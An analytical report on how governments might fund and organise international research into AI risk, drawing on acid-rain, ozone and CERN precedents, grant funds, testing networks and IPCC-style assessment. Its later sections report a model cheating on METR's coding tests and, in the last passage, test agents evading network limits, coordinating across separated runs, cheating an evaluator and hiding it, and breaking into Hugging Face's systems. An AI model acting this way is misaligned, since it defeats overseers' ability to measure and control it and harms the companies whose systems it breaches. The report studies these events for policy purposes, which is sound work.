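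Four selected histories cannot show that research causes good rules. All of them ended in a treaty, so they leave out problems that countries studied together without agreeing on limits, as well as dangers that turned out to need no treaty. Nobody can rerun the 1970s with an earlier sulphur limit or without EMEP. Research, public alarm, cheap technology and diplomacy also changed at the same time, so there are several plausible explanations of which mattered most.

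These cases are more useful for refuting general claims, because one clear exception is enough. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can regulate a harm well before they fully understand it, and their response to climate change shows that understanding a harm does not guarantee good regulation.

### How AI differs

The most troubling difference is that AI changes faster. The shortest gap for an environmental limit was nine years. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only nine years before 2026. Ozone chemistry also stayed the same while scientists studied it, so a reaction rate measured in 1977 was still useful in 1987. But a measurement of what an AI model can do may be out of date when the next model appears.

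Researchers also had easier access to the evidence in the earlier cases than they do with frontier AI, where much of it is inside the companies. Anyone with the right instruments could collect acid rain, measure ozone or record the tremor from a distant explosion. Private companies held some important facts about CFCs, and the 1977 plan called for more detailed data on production and emissions, but scientists could study the damage without a company's permission.

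Limits on CFCs were easier to negotiate and check than limits on carbon dioxide because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, while almost everyone emits carbon dioxide. AI resembles the ozone problem in that only a few companies build the most capable models. This may change, because when developers publish the weights of capable models, the number of people who can run and modify them grows quickly, making the problem more like climate change.

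Substitutes helped to end the use of CFCs. Power companies could likewise burn cleaner fuel or fit equipment to remove sulphur, at a price. Frontier AI has no substitute that offers the same benefits without the risks, although safety research might make the systems themselves safer. The lack of a substitute matters most for a treaty that would ban or cap frontier AI, because developers can test models and report incidents without one.

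AI is more like nuclear testing than ozone because it has military value, and governments are reluctant to limit a technology they see as a source of military strength or to open it to foreign inspection. The acid rain talks offer a modest example of how to handle such secrecy. EMEP's models required emissions data for each square of a map grid, which the Soviet Union refused to provide because it would have revealed where its industry was. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and agreed that the Soviet Union could instead report its national total and its own calculation of how much pollution crossed its western border. This was less detail than the scientists wanted, but the Soviet Union stayed in the programme.

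## What kind of research body, and who would pay for it

The Soviet Union could stay in EMEP partly because the programme only measured and modelled pollution. An international body for AI risk research might have a similarly limited role, or it might run a laboratory with its own scientists and thousands of expensive chips. The work it took on would determine its cost, how much it depended on AI companies and how many governments would join.

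### Four functions

A research body could perform any of four functions, and each has different needs.

| Function | What the body does | What it needs | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Reviews published research and reports what is known | Experts' time, travel money and a small staff | UN Panel, IPCC |
| Joint laboratory | Employs scientists and runs its own experiments | Equipment, permanent staff and steady money for decades | CERN, in physics |
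| Grants | Pays researchers at other institutions | Money, and reviewers to choose the projects | A British-led fund for AI research |
| Testing | Measures what particular AI models can do and how safely they behave | Access to the models, skilled testers and secure computers | National AI safety institutes |

One organisation can combine several of these. The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science ministry, tests models, does its own research and awards grants. It is one of about ten AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Some now use "security" in their names.

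Assessment is the easiest function to set up, but governments that want new experiments before they write rules would have to pay for a laboratory, grants or testing as well.

### Whether the body must be international

Frazier argues that states and nations cannot do the necessary research alone because they lack the money, the range of expertise and the independence. The British institute is a good test of this claim because it is a national body that has been working for several years.

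He argues that risk research needs data and computing power, and that companies own most of both. When he wrote, Meta planned to spend billions of dollars on chips, which no American state could match. He also doubts the National AI Research Resource, a proposed computing facility for researchers in the United States. A federal task force wanted $2.6 billion to start it, and Congress would have to keep renewing the funds. Congress had already tired of one large scientific project, a giant particle collider that the House of Representatives voted to stop funding in 1992, while CERN was working on a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost.

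The example of the UK AI Security Institute suggests that useful research costs less than this. In 2023 the British government promised £100 million, a sum one rich country could afford, to the taskforce that became the institute. *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testing a finished model costs far less than training it, so a research body does not need to match the spending of the companies it studies.

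Most countries could not copy Britain, however. The United Nations panel found that most, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. The argument from money is sound for countries that lack both experts and computers.

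Access to models may matter more than money. The British institute says it has priority access to leading models, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. These arrangements did not require a treaty, but they depend on the companies' goodwill, and a company could reduce access after an unwelcome finding. An international body would have to ask the same companies for access and might get less, because the American government may not want foreign officials examining the country's most advanced systems.

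Researchers with no special access can still study models whose weights are public. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Outsiders would therefore learn of a new hacking ability several months late. That delay would seriously handicap a body meant to give warnings, but it would matter less for a body doing slower, more basic research.

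No country has all the AI talent, and companies hire much of it away from universities. Frazier notes that the ten countries which published the most AI papers between 1997 and 2017 ranged from China and the United States to Spain and South Korea. A national body can get some of the talent its country lacks by funding foreign researchers. The British institute's grant programme drew applications from 42 countries, though the winning projects came from only eight. Some research also requires people from many places. For example, testing whether a model stays safe in Swahili or Korean requires fluent speakers who know what counts as harmful where the language is spoken.

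The argument about independence is the strongest. Frazier expects a national research body to face pressure to help its country's industry, and he points out that the American task force wrote of maintaining "American dominance". The UK government used similar language when it launched the grant programme, saying that solving the problem would "maintain Britain's competitive edge as a leader in AI". This language does not show that anyone softened a finding, but a government in Africa or Asia could reasonably wonder whether an institute with that purpose would study the harms that matter most to its own people.

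A rich country on good terms with the developers can do valuable risk research alone. The main case for an international body is that other countries need research too, and have little say in what the British or American institutes study.

### A laboratory on the model of CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN near Geneva in 1954. Its founding treaty limits it to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and bars it from work for military purposes. The treaty also requires it to cooperate with laboratories in the member states so that they do not duplicate each other's work.

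Each member sends two delegates to the governing council, usually a science administrator and a leading scientist, but has only one vote. The council can decide most things by majority, though it tries to reach consensus and usually does. Frazier contrasts this equal voting with the system at the International Monetary Fund, where countries that pay more have more votes.

A CERN member's payment depends on which programmes it takes part in and on its net national income, averaged over the latest three years. A member with ten times the income of another in the same programmes pays ten times as much, but each has one vote. CERN does not guarantee that it will spend a member's money in that member's country. Members in difficulty can pay late, as Greece needed to during its debt crisis. Some governments pay from the foreign policy budget, which politicians are less likely to cut than the science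 budget.

Over time, several members closed their own particle physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. This made sense because they all needed the same huge machine. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, cost an estimated $4.75 billion to build. About 12,000 researchers from more than 70 countries now work with CERN.

Frazier admires all this but doubts that governments would repeat it for AI. CERN's founders were neighbours with similar values, and they acted just after a world war, when enthusiasm for international bodies was unusually high. An AI laboratory would need many more countries and probably the companies too. Governments would also find it harder to agree on its purpose than on CERN's, because they would have to decide whether it should only test the models that companies send it or also invent ways to make them safer.

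His most serious objection is that AI has military and commercial value, so governments want to keep their best people and chips at home. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict related equipment. Even close allies find it hard to share sensitive research. American law bars Japanese citizens from sensitive US government-sponsored research, and American officials question how well Japan protects secret information. If the United States and Japan struggle to run a sensitive project together, a laboratory that also included China seems unlikely.

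AI research also has less need for a single site than particle physics does. Physicists depend on a collider built in one place, but experiments on AI models can run on rented computers in any country, so governments would save less by building a shared facility. They might still want one for work that needs unusual security, such as examining the weights of an unreleased model.

Frazier's preference for a body like the IPCC fits poorly with his reasons for wanting an international body. He argues that countries must pool money because AI experiments need so much computing power, but a body that reviews published work needs little. The national institutes and companies whose limits he describes would still have to run the expensive experiments.

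### Other plans for a joint laboratory

In May 2022, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, smaller than CERN, in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. It would be based at an American university and run jointly by the United States and "like-minded" allies. The member governments would share the costs and negotiate a founding agreement on its values, research agenda and security rules. The US National Science Foundation would lead it at first. The institute would have its own laboratory, offer fellowships and hold conferences.

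Part of their case is that international research tends to be better. They cite a study of ten large research producers from 2010 to 2019, which found that papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited, followed by those from three countries and then two. This finding is suggestive, but the best scientists may find it easier to attract foreign partners, and their papers might have been just as widely cited if the same people had all worked in one city.

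The plan would avoid many of the obstacles Frazier describes, because allies trust each other more and an existing university can provide buildings and administration. But it would do so by leaving out China. Zhang and colleagues also want it to reinforce American leadership in AI, which is the kind of national purpose Frazier warns against. Research on risk would be only part of its work, alongside basic and applied research meant to show that technology built on democratic values can be profitable.

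Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose the opposite membership. They fear that a race for AI supremacy could lead to war, because the country falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival wins. They think both countries would lose too much by giving up advanced AI, since the same systems could also cure diseases and create wealth. Sharing it would be easy, because anyone can copy a model, but each country would have to trust the other not to share a weaker model and keep a better one secret.

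They propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one to form the best AI laboratory in the world. They suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name "OpenSeek". The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models about equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

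Trust would still be a problem. The joint laboratory reassures both governments only while it remains the best, and neither could be sure the other was not secretly building something better. Goldstein and Salib expect both governments to put their AI investment into the laboratory, but somebody would have to check that they did, which would require the sort of inspection that sceptics of AI treaties think governments will refuse.

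Frazier cites a 2024 report that the EU's science advisers supported the idea of a "CERN for AI". The European projects that followed have mostly been attempts to catch up with America and China. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the phrase for a plan to build "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres where European companies and scientists could train advanced models. That November the Commission began piloting RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and money for scientists who use AI. Both plans share equipment, as CERN does, but neither sets up a treaty-based laboratory for risk research.

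### Grants: the Alignment Project

Governments have made more progress with grants. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend and remain under human control. Its 16 funders include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as philanthropies and investors. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also contribute.

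The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the alignment research fund began with more than £15 million and grew to £27 million as partners joined. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

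Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Researchers can also get computing time and advice from the institute's own alignment team. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, which is designing a system where one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language people can read. Another went to economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, and what changes if designers deliberately make a system forget things. These projects are close to the broad, exploratory work Frazier wants, and funding them required no new treaty or laboratory.

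The companies' money again raises the question of independence. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that the grant does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". The institute runs the selection, and with 16 funders, no single one can easily dictate the agenda. That is a reasonable safeguard for the first round, but it weakens over time because staff who hope for another contribution have a reason not to offend the company.

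The fund's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the institute said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August it said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Some research questions take longer to answer than a single grant lasts, so a team with a good result at the end of its grant may have to look elsewhere for money to follow it up.

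### Testing: the network of institutes

Governments already cooperate on testing too, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they set up in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that, after a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and Britain became its coordinator.

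The network has no laboratory of its own. Its members test models with their own staff and computers, then compare results. They have run at least three joint exercises.

| Date | What they tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | One Meta model, on ordinary tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge | United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Published February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan and Britain |
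| Published July 2025 | AI agents, on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information | Britain, Singapore and Japan |

For the first exercise, the institutes chose Llama-3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download. In *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes how experts from the three countries met every week and recorded each choice that might affect a score, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. They also ran the tests on two software platforms. Such details matter because two governments that set up the same model differently can get different scores, and might then disagree about how dangerous it is only because their settings differed.

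The language exercise came closer to testing risk. Its purpose was to develop a better shared way of testing models across many languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Participants found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, which a test in English alone would have missed. The third exercise also aimed to develop better shared tests, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Both exercises were mainly meant to improve measurement and were not designed to decide whether a particular frontier model was too dangerous to release.

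The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to choose a test for a given purpose, make results comparable and record what happened. It also covers how to find out the most that a model can do, known as capability elicitation, which matters because a tester who gives up early may call a dangerous model safe.

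This kind of progress is slow, and nobody has to follow the guide. But the network has survived a change of name and purpose, and its members include the United States, which has been hostile to international AI rules. Governments seem to find it easier to agree on how to measure a risk than on what to do about it, as they did with acid rain.

### The sums compared

Existing international work on AI risk is very cheap by the standards of either big science or the AI industry.

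| Body or group | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Its report gives no figure | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, voluntarily |
| IPCC | A little over $4 million a year in 2017 | About 25 governments, voluntarily |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $34 million) for the first round | Governments, companies, philanthropies and investors, voluntarily |
| CERN | More than 1 billion Swiss francs a year | Member states, by a formula |
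| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $725 billion planned for 2026 | The companies, for data centres and other capital investment |

The companies' figure comes from a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of the Alignment Project's first round about every 25 minutes. Most of the $725 billion buys equipment that the companies expect to earn money from, and some of it has nothing to do with AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much money risk researchers need. They need far less, but they may not have enough to do the studies that governments want. The Alignment Project turned down more than nine applications in ten. Some of those were no doubt weak, but its reviewers could probably have found good uses for more money.

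A research body that depends on voluntary contributions can lose much of its income when one government withdraws. In 2017 the Trump administration ended American support for the IPCC, which was worth about $2 million a year and covered nearly half of the IPCC's running costs. The IPCC survived on reserves and larger contributions from other countries. These were enough because its scientists work unpaid and its biggest expense is flying them to meetings. A laboratory that lost half its income would have to lay off staff or switch off computers.

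Frazier thinks even the IPCC's methods would cost more if applied to AI. IPCC authors can volunteer partly because its main reports appear only every six or seven years, and some still describe the work as unsustainable. AI reports would have to come out much more often, and AI experts have many well-paid offers, so a body that wanted their help would probably have to pay them.

### Free riding and three ways to pay

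One reason so little money is available is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose there are ten similar countries, and every dollar one of them spends on risk research gives each of the ten a benefit worth 30 cents. The dollar is worth $3 to the group, but the country that spends it gets back only 30 cents, so none of them would pay alone. If all ten pay a dollar, each gets $3 and is $2 better off. But a country that stays out while the other nine pay is $2.70 better off.

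Real countries differ, and a large one may gain enough from research to pay for it whatever the others do. Britain also gets benefits from its institute that it does not have to share, such as skilled officials and early knowledge of new models. This helps explain why national institutes exist and why a common fund is so hard to fill.

Voluntary donations are the quickest way to raise money. They got the UN Panel and the Alignment Project started within months, and they can come from companies and charities as well as governments. But they don't prevent free riding, and donors can withdraw at any time. Secretary-General Guterres has proposed another fund, which might also rely on donations, to help countries build their capacity to deal with AI. According to WAM (2026), he told a summit in Barbados in November that a UN-supported network for this purpose already had 27 centres in five regions.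 Such a fund could help poorer countries test AI in their own conditions, but that is different from paying for research into new dangers.

Assessed dues are compulsory shares that members pay under an agreed formula, as at CERN and, since 1988, in EMEP. They limit free riding among members and make long projects possible, but a country can still refuse to join, pay late or withdraw. Dues also take time to arrange. EMEP's members waited more than three years for their funding protocol to take effect, and a similar delay would be a serious drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI. National income would be the simplest basis for a formula, although it would require large payments from large countries with no AI industry. A formula could add a charge for each country's share of the world's AI computing power, and the United States and China would then pay most of the total.

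A levy would take the money from the developers. A 0.1% charge on the $725 billion would raise $725 million a year, more than 20 times the Alignment Project's first round. Shipping offers a precedent, since companies that receive oil by sea pay into international funds for the victims of tanker spills. A levy seems fair, because the companies would help pay to study risks they create. It would also protect the research body's independence better than a gift, since a company cannot threaten to stop paying a compulsory charge. But the body's income would still grow with the industry, which might make it reluctant to recommend anything that slowed that growth.

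The politics of a levy are harder. Most of the money would have to come from American companies, so the US Congress would need to approve the levy unless other countries charged those companies for access to their markets. Governments would also have to choose what to tax. A tax on capital spending would cover Amazon's warehouses, while a tax on training alone would miss companies that use most of their computing power to run models. Small developers would presumably be exempt, and large ones would look for ways to qualify for the exemption.

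Both compulsory methods, dues and a levy, are a problem for people who want research before any binding rules. Dues need a treaty, though it would bind only governments. A levy is a legal duty on AI developers, and it would have to exist before the research it pays for. In Frazier's cycle, rules fund the later rounds of research, and a levy is an obvious way to do this. The first round would therefore have to run on gifts and national budgets, as early research on acid rain and ozone did. Governments could make those gifts more dependable by promising them for five years at a time.

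### Could joint research make AI more dangerous?

One objection to all these plans is that a well-funded research body might speed up the technology it was supposed to make safer. This clearly applies to the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib want, which would try to build the best models in the world. They reply that two countries working together would feel less pressure to neglect safety than two countries racing. Reducing that pressure might be worth some acceleration, but only if the race stopped. If other companies or a secret national project carried on, the laboratory would add another leading developer to much the same race.

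Safety grants can also advance capabilities. The Alignment Project awarded one of its grants to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of AI training easier to predict and steer. Their method is an alternative to current optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model as it learns. They will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use the change, including one that doesn't care about safety.

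An improvement like this could matter even though the grant is tiny next to company spending, because a good idea is very easy to copy. Research also has unplanned results. The World Wide Web, for example, began at CERN in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information. However, large companies already employ many people to make training faster, and would probably find most such improvements anyway. Refusing every project with a possible commercial use would rule out much of the work on making models controllable.

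The founding treaty could reduce the risk by forbidding the body to train frontier models, just as CERN's treaty excludes military work, and by requiring reviewers to ask whether each project would do more for safety than for capability. Assessment and testing would easily meet both conditions. The ban would restrict a laboratory more, because its scientists would have to study models that companies let them use or older models with public weights.

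An international body that researched AI risks would also soon have dangerous knowledge to keep secret. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need difficult questions about biological weapons and a way to recognise good answers. Methods that defeat a model's safeguards would also be useful to criminals. The need for secrecy would limit how closely the body could follow CERN, whose treaty requires it to publish its results. It also weakens Frazier's reason for expecting an international AI body to be more open than companies or national agencies, which is that it would have no trade or state secrets to protect.

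The institutes in the testing network have begun to deal with this. In a paper described by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, except for details such as chemical, biological or hacking data and ways round a model's safeguards. Withholding the test questions also keeps them useful, because a model trained on the answers would pass without being any safer.

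This keeps the details from the public but doesn't settle which governments may see them. A treaty body with 190 members could hardly give all of them working cyberattacks, and some members would suspect others of joining to get them. The most hazardous tests may therefore have to stay in a few national institutes that trust each other, while a larger body handles assessment and open grants. Governments outside that group would then have to accept conclusions about grave dangers without being able to check the tests behind them.

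## How scattered evidence on AI risks is brought together

A government that cannot check dangerous tests itself has to trust someone else to interpret the results. That interpreter must also combine the results with a lot of other evidence that was not designed for comparison.

### Where the evidence is

Companies publish results from their own safety tests, usually in a long document called a system card, released with a new model. Government institutes use their own methods to test some of the same models and publish some of the results. Academics also run experiments, often on older models or ones with public weights, because those are the ones they can get. Incident databases collect reports of things that went wrong.

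These sources often measure different things. A company may switch off a model's safeguards to see the most it can do, while an academic tests the version that customers use. If the company finds a danger and the academic does not, both may be right. A database counts the harms that somebody noticed and reported, so its numbers may rise because there is more harm or only because people are paying more attention.

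The sources also overlap more than they appear to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. The incident's entry in a public database, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), has a summary that an AI system wrote from a news article, which drew on OpenAI's disclosure. Outside researchers then studied the incident, and the UN Panel wrote a brief that relied partly on their work. At least four documents therefore describe the same event, and two companies held most of the records.

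### One model, three estimates

Even one careful test may not produce a single result. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

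In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts. R&D World reports all three results.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
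| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure marks a model down on tasks it might have solved without cheating, while counting it as success gives credit for exploiting a flaw in the test, which may not help with real work. Leaving the attempts out discards data from some of the most informative tasks, which is why the confidence interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

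The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four to seven months, as in the study the UN Panel cites, that gap represents 18 to 32 months of progress. The scoring rule also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. Under METR's usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If its cheating counts as success, it appears far ahead of both.

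Averaging the figures does not help, because the result, about 117 hours, describes nothing that anyone observed. An assessor has to ask what a government wants to know. The low figure is more relevant to whether people can rely on the model for honest work, and the high one to what it might get done by any available means. The cheating itself may matter more than either figure, and an assessment that copied only one number into a table would leave it out.

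### From a question to a published assessment

The IPCC has spent more than three decades working out how to make such judgments openly. Its latest complete cycle, the sixth, produced three main reports, on the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it. The physical science report shows how the process works.

Scientists first draft an outline of the chapters for governments to approve, as they did in September 2017 for the sixth assessment cycle of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The outline can affect how much coverage a danger gets, because one without its own chapter may get only a few lines. Governments and other organisations then nominate authors, and scientists elected by the governments choose among the nominees. In the sixth cycle, 782 people worked as authors or review editors on three reports, which together cite more than 66,000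 references. The physical science report covered only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, so that it could be finished.

The hardest part is weighing that material, which takes more than counting the papers on each side. Climate scientists, for example, have long asked how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. An American panel estimated 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC still gave the same range in 2013. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C after comparing evidence from measured warming, ancient climates and the physics of clouds. A mistake in reading ancient ice would not cause the same mistake in a modern thermometer record, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement between two studies of ice. Some of the newest computer models showed faster warming than the other evidence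 allowed, so the IPCC did not take their projections at face value.

AI assessors have fewer independent sources. Two laboratory tests of an AI agent may use similar tasks, the same software and the same model, so both may be wrong for the same reason.

IPCC authors also have to describe policy-relevant views that differ from their main finding. The sixth report estimated that, with very high emissions, the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. Scientists disagreed about how quickly the ice sheets might collapse, so the authors added, with low confidence, that they could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. A coastal planner can use the likely range for an ordinary sea wall and the higher figure for a nuclear power station.

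Review takes up much of the remaining time. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can comment on a draft, and the authors must reply to every comment. The physical science report received 23,462 comments on its first draft and 51,387 on its second. The three reports of the sixth cycle received almost 200,000, compared with about 142,000 for the fifth. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies, so critics can check whether the authors addressed an objection.

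Some errors still get through. The IPCC's 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date that came from a campaign group's report and had no scientific basis. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010.

At the end, governments approve the summary line by line with the authors present. The physical science report came out in August 2021, almost four years after governments had approved its outline.

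### What "likely" means in numbers

Ordinary words for probability cause trouble in an international report, because one reader's "likely" is another's "almost certain". The IPCC therefore gives the words fixed meanings, and these are the main ones:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
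| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how well the evidence supports a finding. Authors consider the amount and quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. They are supposed to use the probability terms only when the evidence is strong enough. These terms often reflect the authors' joint judgment as well as a statistical calculation, so "likely" does not mean that somebody measured a frequency of 66%.

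The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpret the IPCC's terms for likelihood. Readers tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the problem.

The IPCC's method would stop an assessor from choosing a favourite number from METR's test. One organisation tested one model on one set of tasks and got three very different answers, so the evidence is limited and agreement is low. An assessor might write, with medium confidence, that Sol can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, and add that nobody has established its upper limit. A minister would probably prefer a single figure such as "71 hours", but the assessor's statement is closer to what METR found.

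### The two international assessments

The two main international assessments of AI differ from the IPCC and from each other.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 100 experts, with Bengio as chair | 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except for military uses |
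| Timetable | A full report about once a year, with shorter updates | An annual report and briefs on particular subjects |
| Disagreement | The text describes opposing views | Members give "broad consensus", not agreement on every point |

A group of writers led by Bengio drafts the International AI Safety Report and has the final say over the text. Experts nominated by governments and international organisations comment on the drafts, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. According to the 2026 report, planning for that edition ran from February to July 2025, so the whole process took about a year. That was too slow for some developments, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates, one on new capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November.

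The International AI Safety Report mostly deals with disagreement by describing it. For example, its first full edition, published in 2025, said that some experts found it implausible that people might lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. This is honest, but a reader cannot tell how many experts held each view or which evidence might change their minds.

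The UN Panel started later and worked faster. Its members first met in March 2026 and finished the *Preliminary Report* in about three months, mostly in online meetings. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the Panel on content. The Panel postponed wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, whereas the IPCC would have held it before. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

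According to its disclaimer, the *Preliminary Report* represents a broad consensus, and members need not endorse every point. This rule allowed 40 people from very different fields to publish a report in three months, but it also hides their disagreements, because readers can't distinguish a finding that all 40 members accept from one that ten of them doubt.

Some of that disagreement became public anyway. In May 2026, The Millennium Project (2026), a think tank that wants a UN convention on artificial general intelligence, circulated remarks it attributed to Bengio. In them, he said other members were much more worried about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and some resisted subjects they saw as hypothetical. He expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow.

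In the published text, the United Nations experts went somewhat further than that. They linked deception to loss-of-control scenarios and wrote that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control were lacking. Enough members could evidently accept this wording. Governments would have learned more from a short note on what the members disagreed about and why.

Neither assessment has adopted the IPCC's probability scale, which is sensible for many AI risks because the evidence would not support a probability. A confidence rating would still be useful, since it needs no number and would distinguish findings that rest on many studies from those that rest on one.

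#### Whether two assessments are wasteful

The two bodies review much of the same evidence on frontier AI. Experts have limited time, and some of them could presumably make better use of it than summarising the same papers twice. However, a second assessment can catch mistakes in the first.

That works only if the second group examines the evidence for itself. The UN Panel often did not do so on frontier AI. It cited the International AI Safety Report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The two bodies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, both because of this reliance and because Bengio had a role in each.

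The Panel also includes evidence that a report on general-purpose AI risk might easily miss, but that matters to many countries that will never build a frontier model. It describes a medical message in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". It compares American data showing a fall of about 15% in employment for young workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect.

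The overlap would be more valuable if the two bodies divided some questions between them and deliberately repeated others. For instance, separate groups could review the same evidence on biological weapons without seeing each other's drafts, then publish an explanation of any differences in their conclusions. This would cost more than a single review, but the extra cost would apply only to the few questions where a mistake could be very serious.

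### A brief written in two months

On 21 September 2026 the UN Panel published its first thematic brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face. The brief was a good test of whether an international assessment can keep up with events.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page introducing the brief, reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access. They also communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

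The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, according to Scientific American. The company had found no sign of changes to its public models but was still checking whether customers' data was affected.

#### What the Panel had to work with

The Panel used the two companies' own accounts, an investigation by METR and wider research on AI agents. It did not examine the systems itself, and probably could not have done so under its mandate to analyse existing research.

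METR is independent of OpenAI, but OpenAI engaged it and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, for this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that METR's review was meant to be brief and to answer specific questions. METR made clear that it would not be a full investigation of the root cause. The Panel therefore depended on OpenAI both for OpenAI's own account and for the access that made the main outside account possible. This does not mean that either account was wrong, and Hugging Face could also check part of what happened from its side.

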